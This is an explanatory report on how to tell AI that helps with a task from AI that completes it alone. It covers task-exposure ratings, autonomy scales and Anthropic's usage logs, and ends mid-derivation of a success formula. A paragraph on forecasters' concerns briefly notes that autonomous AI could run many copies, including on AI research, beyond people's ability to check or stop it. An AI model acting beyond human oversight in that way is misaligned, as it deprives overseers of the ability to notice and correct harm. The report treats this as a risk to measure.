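# Measuring whether AI assists with a task or completes it alone

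## What separates helping with a task from completing it

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems built on large language models, which produce text and code in reply to written requests, in much office, technical and scientific work. A person can stay in charge of the work and use the AI for parts of it, or the AI can do the whole task, from instruction to finished result. Published figures on what AI can do often don't distinguish between these two uses, and a figure that is accurate for one may be far off for the other.

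Suppose a group of clinics has three years of appointment records and wants to know why more patients are missing appointments. Without AI, a skilled analyst would take four hours to clean the records, decide what counts as a missed appointment, compare clinics and months, fit a simple statistical model, draw charts and write a page of findings.

The analyst might ask an AI for help with parts of the work, such as code to merge two files, the meaning of an error message or a clearer chart. The analyst still decides every step and sees every intermediate result, and the work might take three hours instead of four. Or the analyst might spend fifteen minutes writing an instruction, attach the files and come back to a finished page. Somebody then has to read that page, because it could have tidy charts and still get the main finding wrong, for example if the AI counted appointments that the clinics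 cancelled as ones that patients missed. An analyst who notices the error can fix the code by hand or ask the AI to fix it, but if nobody checks, the clinics will act on the wrong finding.

"AI can do this analysis" may mean that AI saves an analyst time, that analysts do hand such work over to it, that it gets the analysis right by itself in half of all attempts, or that clinics can use its output without anyone reviewing it. Any of these can be true while the others are false. An AI that always makes the same mistake in the same place never succeeds alone, yet it saves hours for an analyst who knows where to look. An AI can also perform well alone without improving the work of the people who use it. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (Autor and Manyika, 2025) describes an experiment with CheXpert, a tool for reading medical scans that outperformed two-thirds of the participating radiologists.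 Giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average, because they often overrode confident predictions and deferred to uncertain ones.

### Terms and quantities

Here, a task is a piece of work with a result that someone can judge, such as the page of findings. A job is a set of tasks and the work of deciding which of them to do. CheXpert was built for one task, and Autor and Manyika point out that it could not take in the medical histories and conversations that the rest of a radiologist's job depends on.

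Assistance means AI use in which a person still does, steers or checks part of the task. Delegation means handing a whole task to an AI, whether or not the AI succeeds. Autonomous completion means that the AI produces an acceptable result with no human help after the initial instruction. The analyst who sent off the clinic records delegated the task, but the cancelled appointments kept the AI from completing it autonomously. The episode became assistance once the analyst stepped in to repair the result.

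Work that a human checks is hard to classify. If the analyst reads the page and finds nothing to change, the AI completed the task autonomously. But the clinics still paid for a reader, and could have saved that cost only by trusting the page unread. By Autor and Manyika's strict test, automation has not delivered what it promised if a human expert must stand by as a fail-safe against catastrophe. An AI that is right nineteen times in twenty may still fail that test if the twentieth result does harm and can't be told apart from the rest.

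An agent is an AI model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without a prompt for each step. In *Defining AI Agents*, however, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no standard definition and compared two companies' wordings. OpenAI defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition requires only that the model direct its own process and use of tools. A system that runs for an hour on its own and then needs human help to finish fits Anthropic's wording and arguably fails OpenAI's, so readers can infer little from the word "agent" about whether a product completes tasks.

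Four quantities describe any such episode. The values for the clinic analysis are invented for illustration.

| Symbol | Meaning | Clinic analysis |
|---|---|---|
| T | Time a skilled person needs without AI | 4 hours |
| i | Time to write the instruction | 15 minutes |
| r | Time to review the result | 45 minutes |
| p | Chance that the AI's unaided result is acceptable | one half |

All four depend on more than the AI. T depends on the person, because someone who knows the clinics' records might take three hours and a newcomer eight. Writing the instruction can also be much of the work. An analyst who spells out which records to drop, which appointments count as missed and which model to fit has already done most of the work that takes judgement.

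Review time depends on the reviewer. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026), an essay on AI agents in social science, argues that people who took no part in producing an output cannot reliably verify it. That seems too strong, since a reader who has never seen the code can still compare the total of missed appointments with the clinics' own count. But such a check catches only the errors somebody thought to look for, and it would miss a badly chosen comparison between clinics.

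p has no value until someone sets an acceptance standard, meaning the test that a result must pass. Requiring only that code run without an error message is a low standard, and requiring a page that the head of the clinics would sign is a much higher one. A p of one half is also ambiguous. The AI might fail at random on half of all analyses of this kind, or it might always succeed on half of them and always fail on the rest, such as those that involve merged clinics. An analyst can learn not to give the AI analyses that involve merged clinics, but can only catch random failures by reviewing the AI's work.

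Whether AI helps or completes the work also depends on whether one looks at a single step or the whole task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of AI in production, sorts the steps of a process into three modes. A worker does a manual step without AI. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person verifies the output. In an automated step, AI does the work and nobody verifies that step's output. A firm can run several automated steps into one augmented step, so that a person checks only the end of the chain. This saves review time but lowers the chance of success, because every step must succeed. Three independent steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed about 73% of the time. If an attempt fails, the worker prompts and checks again, so the expected time is the time per attempt divided by the chance of success. A chain that succeeds half the time takes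 two attempts on average. In this model, a task can therefore include automated steps without AI completing the whole task alone, because a person may still check the result.

The comparison is simpler for assistance. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) separates the time a person needs to do a task independently, T, from the time the same task takes with AI help. The difference shows whether the help saves time. The paper also separates both times from what people expect, so a feeling of speed does not count as a saving. When someone delegates, the time with AI is the sum of i, r and the time spent on any repairs, and delegation saves time only if this total is less than T.

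*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared the workflows of people with and without AI tools. Those who used AI for selected steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who used it for the whole process worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check, debug and correct what the AI produced. The steps people took also changed. Workflows were 84.0% aligned among people working without AI, compared with 76.8% for those who used AI for selected steps and 40.3% for those who used it for the whole process, whose time went into messaging the AI and reviewing its programs. The groups are not fully comparable, because people who relied on AI for everything tended to have less expertise in the task, which might have made them slower at checking. Better AI since 2025 may also have changed the balance.

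### The O*NET database

Several of the measures in later sections need a list of the tasks people do at work, and nearly all of them use the one in the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a free public database sponsored by the US Department of Labor and updated every quarter. Release 31.0 has 18,838 task statements and 1,016 occupation titles, 923 of which have detailed data. Each task statement links to progressively broader descriptions of activity, up to 41 general ones, so researchers can compare work across occupations.

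The O*NET profile of data scientists lists 16 tasks. The clinic analysis involves several of them, such as cleaning raw data with statistical software, analysing large data sets and creating charts. It leaves out others, such as identifying business problems that data could address and recommending solutions to the people in charge. An AI that did the clinic analysis perfectly would still have done only some of the occupation's tasks.

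O*NET's task ratings cover importance, relevance and frequency, but not how long a task takes. A duration field would be hard to add because each O*NET task is really a category of tasks. "Clean and manipulate raw data using statistical software" might describe ten minutes' work or a month's. An O*NET task has no single T and no stated acceptance standard, so researchers who want either must supply it themselves. Researchers usually score each task statement and average the scores up to the occupation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, 2026), for instance, weights each task by its importance rating, which measures how central the task is to the occupation, not how many hours it takes up.

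### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were dividing work between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how operators control undersea vehicles remotely, with varying degrees of automation. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' AI agents by risk, traces the ten-level scale in that work through a later refinement by Parasuraman and colleagues and the levels of driving automation in the engineering standard SAE J3016 to recent scales for AI.

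*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI on two separate scales. The first measures skill by the percentage of skilled adults whom a system matches or beats. The second describes how people and AI work together, in six levels. At the lowest level, a person does everything. The AI then becomes a tool for minor sub-tasks, a consultant that takes a substantive role when a person calls on it, and an equal collaborator. At the fifth level, "expert", the AI leads the work while a person gives guidance or does sub-tasks. At the sixth, "agent", the AI is fully autonomous. Greater skill makes the higher levels possible, but people can still choose lower ones. For example, Morris and colleagues note that a driving instructor may want a car that cannot drive itself, even when self-driving cars can go everywhere.

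*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (The "consultant" is the user in this scale and the AI in the other.) To show that the levels do not track the agent's skill, the paper follows one agent through all five with the same model, tools and request, which is for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis, but leaves the reading of reports to the agent. A consultant comments on the plan and the findings but no longer does the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle or needs consent, for instance at a login page. An observer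 can watch the activity log and press an emergency stop, but otherwise just receives a finished report.

The levels on this scale differ in how much of the planning, steering and checking a person does, and therefore in the values of i and r. The agent's ability stays the same throughout. A high level means that nobody will step in, but it doesn't determine p, since a poor agent can run without supervision and produce rubbish.

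Other scales have similar names but measure related, different things. *Data Agents* (2026) adapts the driving levels to data work such as the clinic analysis. Its fourth level requires neither supervision nor explicit instructions, so both r and i disappear. At that level, the agent would notice the rise in missed appointments without being asked. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) grades how much accountability an organisation will take on for an agent, from "hands on" to "mind off", and expects most real applications to stay in the lower three of its five levels.

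Feng and colleagues also propose measuring an agent's level of autonomy through what they call assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses a chosen pass rate, a standby user gives approvals in the next round, then advice in the following one, and so on until the agent passes. The result is the least human involvement the agent needs to succeed. This fits poorly with their claim that autonomy is a design choice, since an agent that passes alone reaches the top level through skill. However, assisted evaluation measures the line between assistance and autonomous completion more directly than a plain pass rate does, because it shows how much help a failing agent needed.

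### Why forecasters care, and what the evidence measures

People who forecast risks from advanced AI care whether it needs human help. As long as someone must steer or check every piece of work, the supply of such people limits how much AI can do, and someone is in a position to notice harm. An AI that completes long tasks alone can run as many copies as the available computers allow, including on AI research itself. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues on similar grounds that people give up control as AI becomes more autonomous. Safety policies at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a threshold for risk. Feng and colleagues object that such a threshold can miss the danger, because an agent that fails to earn money alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" poses much the same risk as one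 that needs no click. Their objection is strong when the missing help is easy to provide, but much weaker when it would take an expert an afternoon.

The kinds of evidence differ in what they measure. Controlled trials give AI to some people and withhold it from others to measure uplift, the gain in speed or output. Benchmarks test AI working alone and estimate p for tasks whose T the researchers have measured or estimated. Reviews by professionals also assess unaided work, but the standard is whether an expert would accept it. Records of work handed to agents show delegation and sometimes what happened to the result. Usage logs show which tasks people bring to an AI product and how they use it, although Lee and colleagues observe that conversations rarely reveal whether the user handed a task off or only got help with it. For exposure ratings, a person or an AI model reads a task statement,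 usually from O*NET, and judges whether AI could cut the time the task takes by a set amount at equal quality, without attempting the task.

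## Ratings of which tasks AI could speed up

Exposure ratings cover more kinds of work than any other evidence on what AI can do, because nobody has to run an AI on a task or wait for workers to adopt one. The best known are from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team based mostly at OpenAI. *GPTs are GPTs* counts a task as exposed if access to a language model, or to software built on one, would at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality.

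### The halving test

Each task gets one of four labels. E1 means a chatbot alone could halve the time the task takes. E2 means a chatbot alone could not, but someone could build software on top of the model that would, such as a tool that searches a company's documents. E3 is for tasks that need the AI to view or create images, and the paper's analyses merge it with E2. All other tasks are labeled E0.

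Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill using the most powerful OpenAI model of the time. They assumed that the model could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless someone supplied it. Quality counted as equal if a reviewer could not tell whether the worker had used AI. Regardless of the model's ability, raters had to give E0 to anything that the law requires a human to do, and to tasks that end in a decision about someone's livelihood, such as hiring or grading.

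A rater would judge "clean and manipulate raw data using statistical software", an O*NET task for data scientists, without anyone giving the model data to clean. The rater can first look for reasons to answer E0, but the task requires no physical work or meeting in person, no law reserves it for humans, and it produces a clean data set, not a decision about anyone's livelihood. Next, the rater considers the chatbot alone. It can't read three years of a clinic group's appointment records, because they won't fit into 2,000 words. But it can write code to clean them, and the rubric's examples of E1 include writing code for work that people used to do by hand. A rater who thinks that most of the time goes into writing and fixing code would choose E1. One who thinks that it goes into finding out what the clinics meant by each column would choose E2, because that would take a tool that searches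 the clinics' own documents. A rater who is unsure whether the model would save at least half the time has to choose E0.

### From labels to shares of the workforce

People labelled a subset of O*NET's tasks and all 2,087 of its "detailed work activities", which several occupations can share. The authors labelled the clearly physical activities. Annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI labelled the rest, mostly without knowing which occupations an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 labelled all 19,265 tasks.

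The people and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 in 80.8% of cases. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by assigning it at random. The correlation between their E1 labels was 0.22, and these figures imply that GPT-4 gave the label to only about a third of the tasks that people had labelled E1. When E1 and E2 are combined, the correlation rises to 0.65. Raters therefore agreed fairly well on whether a language model might someday help with a task, but much less on whether the existing chatbot already did.

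To get from tasks to occupations, Eloundou and colleagues averaged the labels within each occupation, giving the tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice the weight of the others. They did this in three ways:

| Measure | Credit for E1 | Credit for E2 and E3 |
|---|---|---|
| α (alpha) | 1 | 0 |
| β (beta) | 1 | 0.5 |
| ζ (zeta) | 1 | 1 |

An occupation with ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0, scores 0.2 on α, 0.4 on β and 0.6 on ζ. The β score gives E2 tasks half credit to account for the extra investment that new software needs, but this weight has no empirical basis.

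The paper's most quoted figures use β. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The other two measures give very different results from the same labels. Based on the human raters' labels, only 3% of workers had over half of their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, while up to 49% had half or more exposed when E2 counted in full. In the version of *GPTs are GPTs* that *Science* published in 2024, the corresponding shares of jobs are 1.8% and just over 46%. All these figures are based on the models of early 2023 and the software people then expected, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

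### What a label leaves open about autonomy

Eloundou and colleagues defined exposure "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects", and the halving test makes it impossible to recover the distinction afterwards. If a task takes a person T hours without AI and H hours with it, the task is exposed whenever H is at most T/2, so it gets the same label whether H is T/2 or zero. The four-hour clinic analysis passes whether the analyst still works on it for two hours or does nothing.

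A task can even pass when the AI usually fails. Suppose the analyst delegates the work, reviews each result and starts again after a failure. In the symbols of the clinic example, the analyst needs (i + r)/p on average, and the task is exposed when

(i + r)/p ≤ T/2

If the instruction takes 15 minutes, the review takes 45 and the AI succeeds half the time, the average is two hours, which just meets the test for a four-hour task. If the instruction and the review took only 20 minutes together, the success rate could be as low as one in six.

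Conversely, an AI might write a routine email perfectly every time, but if a person needs four minutes to write the email and three to explain it to the AI, the task is labeled E0.

Eloundou and colleagues defend the test by saying that, in their own trial labelling, a halving of time corresponded closely to a model being able to do the core part of a task or nearly all of it. This was an impression they formed from reading task descriptions. A model that does the core part still leaves the rest to a person, so it assists with the task rather than completing it alone.

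Finer bands improve on this only slightly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) uses cut-offs at time savings of 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, which separate small savings from large ones. But the top band still includes tasks that take a person almost a quarter of the original time.

### Direct ratings of automation

The same team tried a second rubric, in which GPT-4 rated how far a language model could automate each task, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely) in steps of 0.25. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports that these scores average 0.32 across occupations and have a correlation of about 0.94 with β across tasks.

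That correlation may be high because GPT-4 made much the same judgement when it rated exposure and automation. This seems more likely than the literal reading, that the tasks AI speeds up are nearly always the ones it can do alone. When the original team had GPT-4 apply two wordings of the exposure rubric, the resulting β scores correlated at only 0.705, which is lower than the correlation between the automation and exposure scores.

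An occupation's average score doesn't show what share of the job a language model could fully automate, though Steele and Cruz read it that way. Ten tasks that score 0.5 each have the same average as five tasks that AI can do completely and five that it can't do at all, but AI can't complete any of the first ten.

Epoch AI's *Challenges in predicting AI automation*, a review of forecasting methods, argues more broadly that many approaches do not separate full from partial automation, which makes it hard to turn their results into clear predictions. Some later ratings try to separate the two. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) asked GPT-4o whether "AGI (e.g., large language models like GPT-4)" could "potentially perform the task without human intervention". This question is about autonomous completion, but it equates a hypothetical general intelligence with a 2023 chatbot,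 and the word "potentially" makes almost any answer defensible.

The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) has a more careful scale. Level 1 is for "assistive contact only", where technology may help but people do about as much of the core work as before. At level 2, a meaningful share of the work can move away from people, but they remain central. At level 3, a large share can move, or the task is mostly automatable. Raters must also consider cost and reliability in a named country. A scale like this would separate the clinic analyst who gets help with error messages from the one who only reads a finished page, though even at level 3 someone may still check the result.

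However, raters still disagree when the wording is direct. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight language models scored tasks for automation on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the lowest scores, averaging 0.274. The two models that gave the highest scores averaged 0.438, which is 1.6 times as high.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, rated human involvement instead. At H1 on their Human Agency Scale, an AI agent handles the task entirely on its own. At H2 it needs a little human input to perform at its best, and at H3 the human and the agent are equal partners who do better together than either would alone. At H4 the agent needs human input to succeed, and at H5 it cannot function without continuous human involvement. The study covered 844 O*NET tasks in 104 occupations. About 1,500 workers said how much involvement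 they wanted in tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI experts judged how much the technology required.

In 45.2% of the occupations, H3 was the level workers wanted most often. For 47.5% of tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. The workers were stating preferences, so only the experts' ratings bear on what AI can do, and the experts had not watched an agent attempt the tasks. The scale also switches standards in the middle, from what gives the best result (H2 and H3) to what it takes to get a result at all (H4 and H5). A task could therefore be rated H3 even if an agent could do it acceptably alone, because a person would improve the result.

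### Rubrics rewritten for agents

In 2023, raters imagined a chatbot that could not open a web page. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) argues that the weaknesses of the 2023 scores compound one another, because the scores combine an old model, an American list of occupations and a view of work as separate tasks. Researchers still used the scores in employment studies in 2026.

In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) kept the four labels and the halving test but changed the imagined AI to an agent that plans, browses the web and works in ordinary office software. E1 now includes many tasks that once needed special software, such as structured web research and routine administration in a browser. E2 is for tasks where the agent would need something more, such as reliable access to a company's internal databases.

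Their main argument is that a language model given only a task description labels the task using associations between it and AI picked up in training, and nobody can inspect the grounds for the label. The labels were also unstable. When the researchers raised the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words from 0 to 1, more than 20% of tasks changed label. That share fell below 1.6% when they gave the models news reports and research abstracts about AI, along with O*NET's survey data on working conditions in the occupation.

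The stability is welcome, but a model given the same articles each time will tend to give the same answer whether or not the articles are right. To see whether the labels had also improved, Mouchel and colleagues had five people choose between the two methods' labels for 200 tasks on which the methods disagreed. The majority preferred the evidence-based label in 70.1% of cases and the other in 24.3%. The five were authors and members of their research group, and they agreed with one another only moderately, so this is weak evidence that the new labels are correct.

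The same researchers later published an index that anyone can recompute (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026, *Who Counts as Exposed?*). They had seven openly available models label 18,796 pairs of occupation and task, with and without added context. The context consisted of retrieved articles, the data on working conditions, and an instruction to split each task into steps and label the task by the step that takes up most of the time. They also made versions of the index in which they weighted the seven models to fit records of how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI.

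Despite three years of progress in AI, the average task score with the context package was 0.311, about a tenth below the 0.348 of the 2023 labels. Without the package it was 0.465, a third above them. The design can't show which part of the package lowered the scores, but the instruction about steps has an obvious effect on jobs with some paperwork and a lot of contact with people. In the version with context and fitted weights, the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 and the score for court reporters from 0.96 to 0.21, while the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86.

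The credit for E2 and E3 matters even more. GPT-4 labeled 41.4% of tasks E2 or E3 in 2023, while the new models, with context, labeled between 12% and 24% that way. The next table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5. Both versions of the 2026 index in the table use the context package.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | 2023 labels | 2026 index, models weighted equally | 2026 index, fitted to usage |
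|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The same 2023 labels yield anywhere from 5.5 to 74.1 million exposed workers, depending on how they are counted. The ranking of occupations varies less. At the usual half credit, the ranking in the fitted index has a correlation of 0.92 with the 2023 ranking. But the correlation drops to 0.54 if only E1 counts, which is the reading closest to what AI can do today without further engineering.

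None of this brings the index closer to measuring autonomy, because a task's label still depends on how much time a person saves, even though the imagined AI is now an agent.

### How much of this is guesswork

Critics of exposure ratings object that the raters are guessing at performance they have never observed. For example, the 2023 rubric illustrated E1 with a task of computer scientists, "apply theoretical expertise and innovation to create or apply new technology". The stated reason was that a model can learn theoretical expertise in training and that the principles to be adapted fit into a text prompt. That is a reason to think the model could discuss the subject, but nobody checked whether it would have let a researcher in 2023 invent things in half the time. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their annotators came from a narrow range of occupations and might have misjudged unfamiliar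 work.

The main argument for the ratings is that they cover every occupation in O*NET, including those where few people have tried AI. Usage logs can't do this because they depend on adoption. In the data that Mouchel and colleagues matched to their index, Anthropic's score of Claude use was above zero for only 7.6% of tasks. Many of the remaining tasks may be ones that AI could do well but that people do with another product or haven't thought of giving to an AI.

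The same data allow a rough test of the guesses. When a task with recorded Claude use is paired with one without, the 2023 labels rank the used task higher 76.6% of the time, counting ties as half, where chance would give 50%. Part of this success is built in, because the usage score is defined as zero for any task the 2023 labels put at E0. Among tasks those labels rated E1, E2 or E3, the figure is only 54.3%, while the new models reach 64% to 67%. Use is an imperfect measure, since people also use AI for tasks where it saves far less than half their time. Still, the 2023 raters seem to have been able to distinguish tasks like roofing from tasks like report writing, but to have had very little ability to tell which kinds of report writing AI would be good at.

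These ratings are enough to map where AI might matter and to choose which tasks to study more closely. To find out whether an AI can finish one of those tasks unaided, a forecaster has to have it try, which costs far more per task than a rating.

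## Logs of how people use AI assistants

People already give AI an enormous number of real tasks, and the companies that run the products keep logs of them. With these logs, researchers can study what people actually asked AI to do instead of relying on raters' guesses about what it could speed up. The most detailed public series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which covers Claude. It began with *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), which analyzed over four million conversations. Anthropic then published new editions every few months, but as of mid-November 2026 it had not updated the index since June 26.

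### How the index works

The index covers two ways of using Claude. In the chat product, Claude.ai, a person types messages and reads the replies. Through the application programming interface (API), a company's software sends requests to Claude and uses the answers, often with nobody watching. The January 2026 edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026), uses a million random conversations from chat and a million records from the API, all from one week in November 2025. Each chat record is a whole conversation, while an API record is a single request and its reply, even if it comes from the middle of a longer exchange, because the data doesn't link requests to each other.

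Claude reads the anonymised transcripts and answers a fixed list of questions about each. The researchers work with the totals. The system drops any group that is too small, such as a task with fewer than 15 conversations in one country.

*Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) describes matching a conversation to an O*NET task by placing the conversation and the task statements in a shared mathematical space and choosing the nearest statement. In November 2025, the most common match in both products was modifying software to correct errors, which accounted for 6% of chats and 10% of API records. A match gives little information about the size of the work, since fixing one line of the clinic analyst's code and reworking a company's entire program could both match that task.

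Claude also classifies how the user and Claude worked together, using one of five patterns that Anthropic groups under automation or augmentation. The examples from the clinic analysis are invented.

| Pattern | Group | What the user does | Clinic analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Asks for the finished page in one instruction |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Hands over a task and reports back as needed | Pastes in error messages until the code runs |
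| Task iteration | Augmentation | Works on the task jointly with Claude | Revises the charts with Claude over several versions |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asks for information or an explanation | Asks what a statistical term means |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Asks Claude to look for mistakes in a finished page |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to tell apart. In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic's example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. That user is steering the work, so Claude is assisting, even though Anthropic classifies feedback loops as automation.

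### The shares since early 2025

The table shows the shares for the three periods for which Anthropic's main reports include them. A few per cent of chats fit none of the five patterns.

| Data from | Chat: automation | Chat: augmentation | Chat: directive only | API: automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% | – |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% | 77% |
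| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% | about 75% |

The jump in directive use by August 2025 attracted attention because automation had overtaken augmentation in chat for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) suggested in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the models had become better at getting things right on the first attempt, or that users had learned to trust them with whole tasks. Three months later, augmentation was ahead again. Anthropic thought new features, such as file creation and memory that lasts between conversations, might have encouraged more collaborative use.

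Changes in the classifier may explain at least part of the reversal. Anthropic uses a recent version of Claude to classify the chats, and the version changes between editions. When Appel and colleagues ran the August chats through two versions, one labelled 49% of them automation and the other 45%. The fall from August to November was also four points and coincided with another change of classifier, so it might not reflect any change in behaviour. The earlier rise is better supported, since Appel and colleagues still found a significant increase in directive use with the older classifier.

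The March 2026 edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), describes data from February but gives no overall shares in its main text. It reports that augmentation rose slightly in both products, while automation in the API "decreased sharply". The share of API traffic that fitted none of the patterns must therefore have grown substantially. A likely cause is Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programming, which by then made up a large share of the API sample. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and a single request read in isolation may not look like any kind of collaboration.

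The main text of the June edition doesn't give an overall share either, but it compares products. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in chat or Cowork, a newer Anthropic product for office work, had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Anthropic also rates how much decision-making users leave to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code scored higher even when the products ran the same class of model. So how people divide work with an AI depends on the product as well as the model's abilities.

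The automation share also depends on who the users are. Anthropic found in the March edition that users who had signed up at least six months earlier iterated more and gave fewer directive prompts than newer users. Their conversations were also about five percentage points more likely to succeed, or three points when compared within the same narrow tasks. Appel and colleagues found less automation in countries where people used Claude more, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. A rising automation share may mean that the AI has improved or that many beginners have joined. The share could also fall while the AI improves, if users learn that iterating gets them better results.

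### What an automation label cannot show

A chat log shows what the user asked for, but not whether they checked, corrected or discarded the result after the chat ended. Suppose the clinic analyst writes one instruction, receives the page of findings and closes the chat, then spends 45 minutes comparing the page with the clinics' own records, notices the cancelled appointments and corrects the numbers by hand. Another analyst sends the same instruction and forwards the page unread. The two transcripts are identical, so both get the directive label.

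The opposite error is also possible. If Claude produces an acceptable page on the first try and the analyst then asks several questions about the method, the conversation may be labeled augmentation even though Claude completed the analysis alone.

API records have the same gap. A program might send Claude's reply directly to a customer or show it as a draft to an employee for approval, and the request and reply would look the same in both cases. An automation label also doesn't mean that the automation worked. In November 2025, about three quarters of API records had that label, but Claude judged only 49% of all API records successful, so at least a quarter were both labeled as automation and judged unsuccessful.

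Surveys can collect information that the logs miss. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed adults about their use of AI for ten common work tasks. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, but only 6% with no changes. AI rarely did most or all of a task. The share was highest among people who design software or computer systems, at 10%, and was below 7% for the other nine tasks. The answers rely on memory and cover every AI product, so they can't be compared directly with Claude's logs. People may also have read an output carefully before using it unchanged. Still, if so few outputs are used unchanged, it would be a mistake to treat an automation share of nearly half as the share of work that AI completes alone.

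### Time, autonomy and success as a model judges them

The January 2026 edition added measures closer to the quantities in the clinic example. Claude estimates how long a competent professional would need without AI (T) and how long the user and Claude took together. It rates autonomy on the 1-to-5 scale and judges whether it succeeded at the task, which gives a rough estimate of p. It also assesses whether the task was for work, how much education one needs to understand the prompt, and whether the user could have done the task without help.

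Autonomy in this sense is separate from automation. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is directive but leaves Claude very little to decide.

| Average, November 2025 | Chat | API |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time without AI | 3.1 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Estimated time with AI | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Judged successful | 67% | 49% |

Anthropic calculates speedup by dividing the time a task takes without AI by the time it takes with AI. In chat, the speedup was about 9 times for tasks whose prompts require a high-school education to understand and 12 times for those that require a college degree. Speedups were higher in the API. All of these are far larger than the speedup of about 1.2 times that *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* reports for people who used AI for selected steps.

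Much of the difference may come from work that the transcript doesn't record. If a 15-minute conversation replaces four hours of work on the clinic analysis, the speedup is 16-fold. Including the 45 minutes of review reduces it to fourfold. If the page turns out to be useless and the analyst redoes everything by hand, the total is five hours, an hour longer than without AI. Claude can try to allow for review and rework in its estimate, but it can't see them in the transcript. Claude also estimates the times both with and without AI, though Anthropic reports that Claude's estimates correlate with the time people actually spent on software tasks.

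Anthropic tried to account for failure when it estimated effects on the economy. Its speedups implied that US labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. Multiplying each task's time saving by its success rate reduced this to 1.2 points for chat and 1.0 for the API. The adjustment is probably too small, because it treats a failure as saving no time when a failure actually wastes time. If the clinic analyst spends one hour on instruction and review and half the attempts succeed, each success saves three hours, so this method gives an average saving of 1.5 hours. But each failure wastes an hour before the analyst starts over, so the true average is one hour.

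The success rates depend on a weak standard for accepting work as successful. Anthropic compared Claude's verdicts on chats with a human researcher's, using a small set of conversations that users had submitted with feedback. Asking Claude a simple question about success produced verdicts closer to the researcher's than asking an elaborate one. But both Claude and the researcher were judging only a transcript. Neither would know about the cancelled appointments, so the clinics' faulty page would probably pass. Anthropic describes the new measures as directionally accurate and warns against taking any of them as exact, which seems fair.

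### The task length at which success falls to half

Success falls as tasks get longer. In the API data, it drops from around 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% for those of five hours or more. Anthropic fitted a straight line through the success rates of O*NET tasks, and the line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, success declines more gradually, and the line crosses 50% at about 19 hours, an extrapolation beyond the data. Anthropic notes in a summary of the report that most of these conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

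The person in the chat accounts for much of the gap, if Anthropic's reading is right. Suppose a task has n steps, the AI gets each step right with probability q, and one uncorrected error spoils the result. Working alone, it succeeds with probability

qⁿ

Now let a person read along, who notices and repairs a share c of the errors before the next step. The chance that a step leaves an error behind shrinks from 1 − q to (1 − q)(1 − c), and the whole task succeeds with probability

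[1 − (1 − q)(1 − c)]ⁿ

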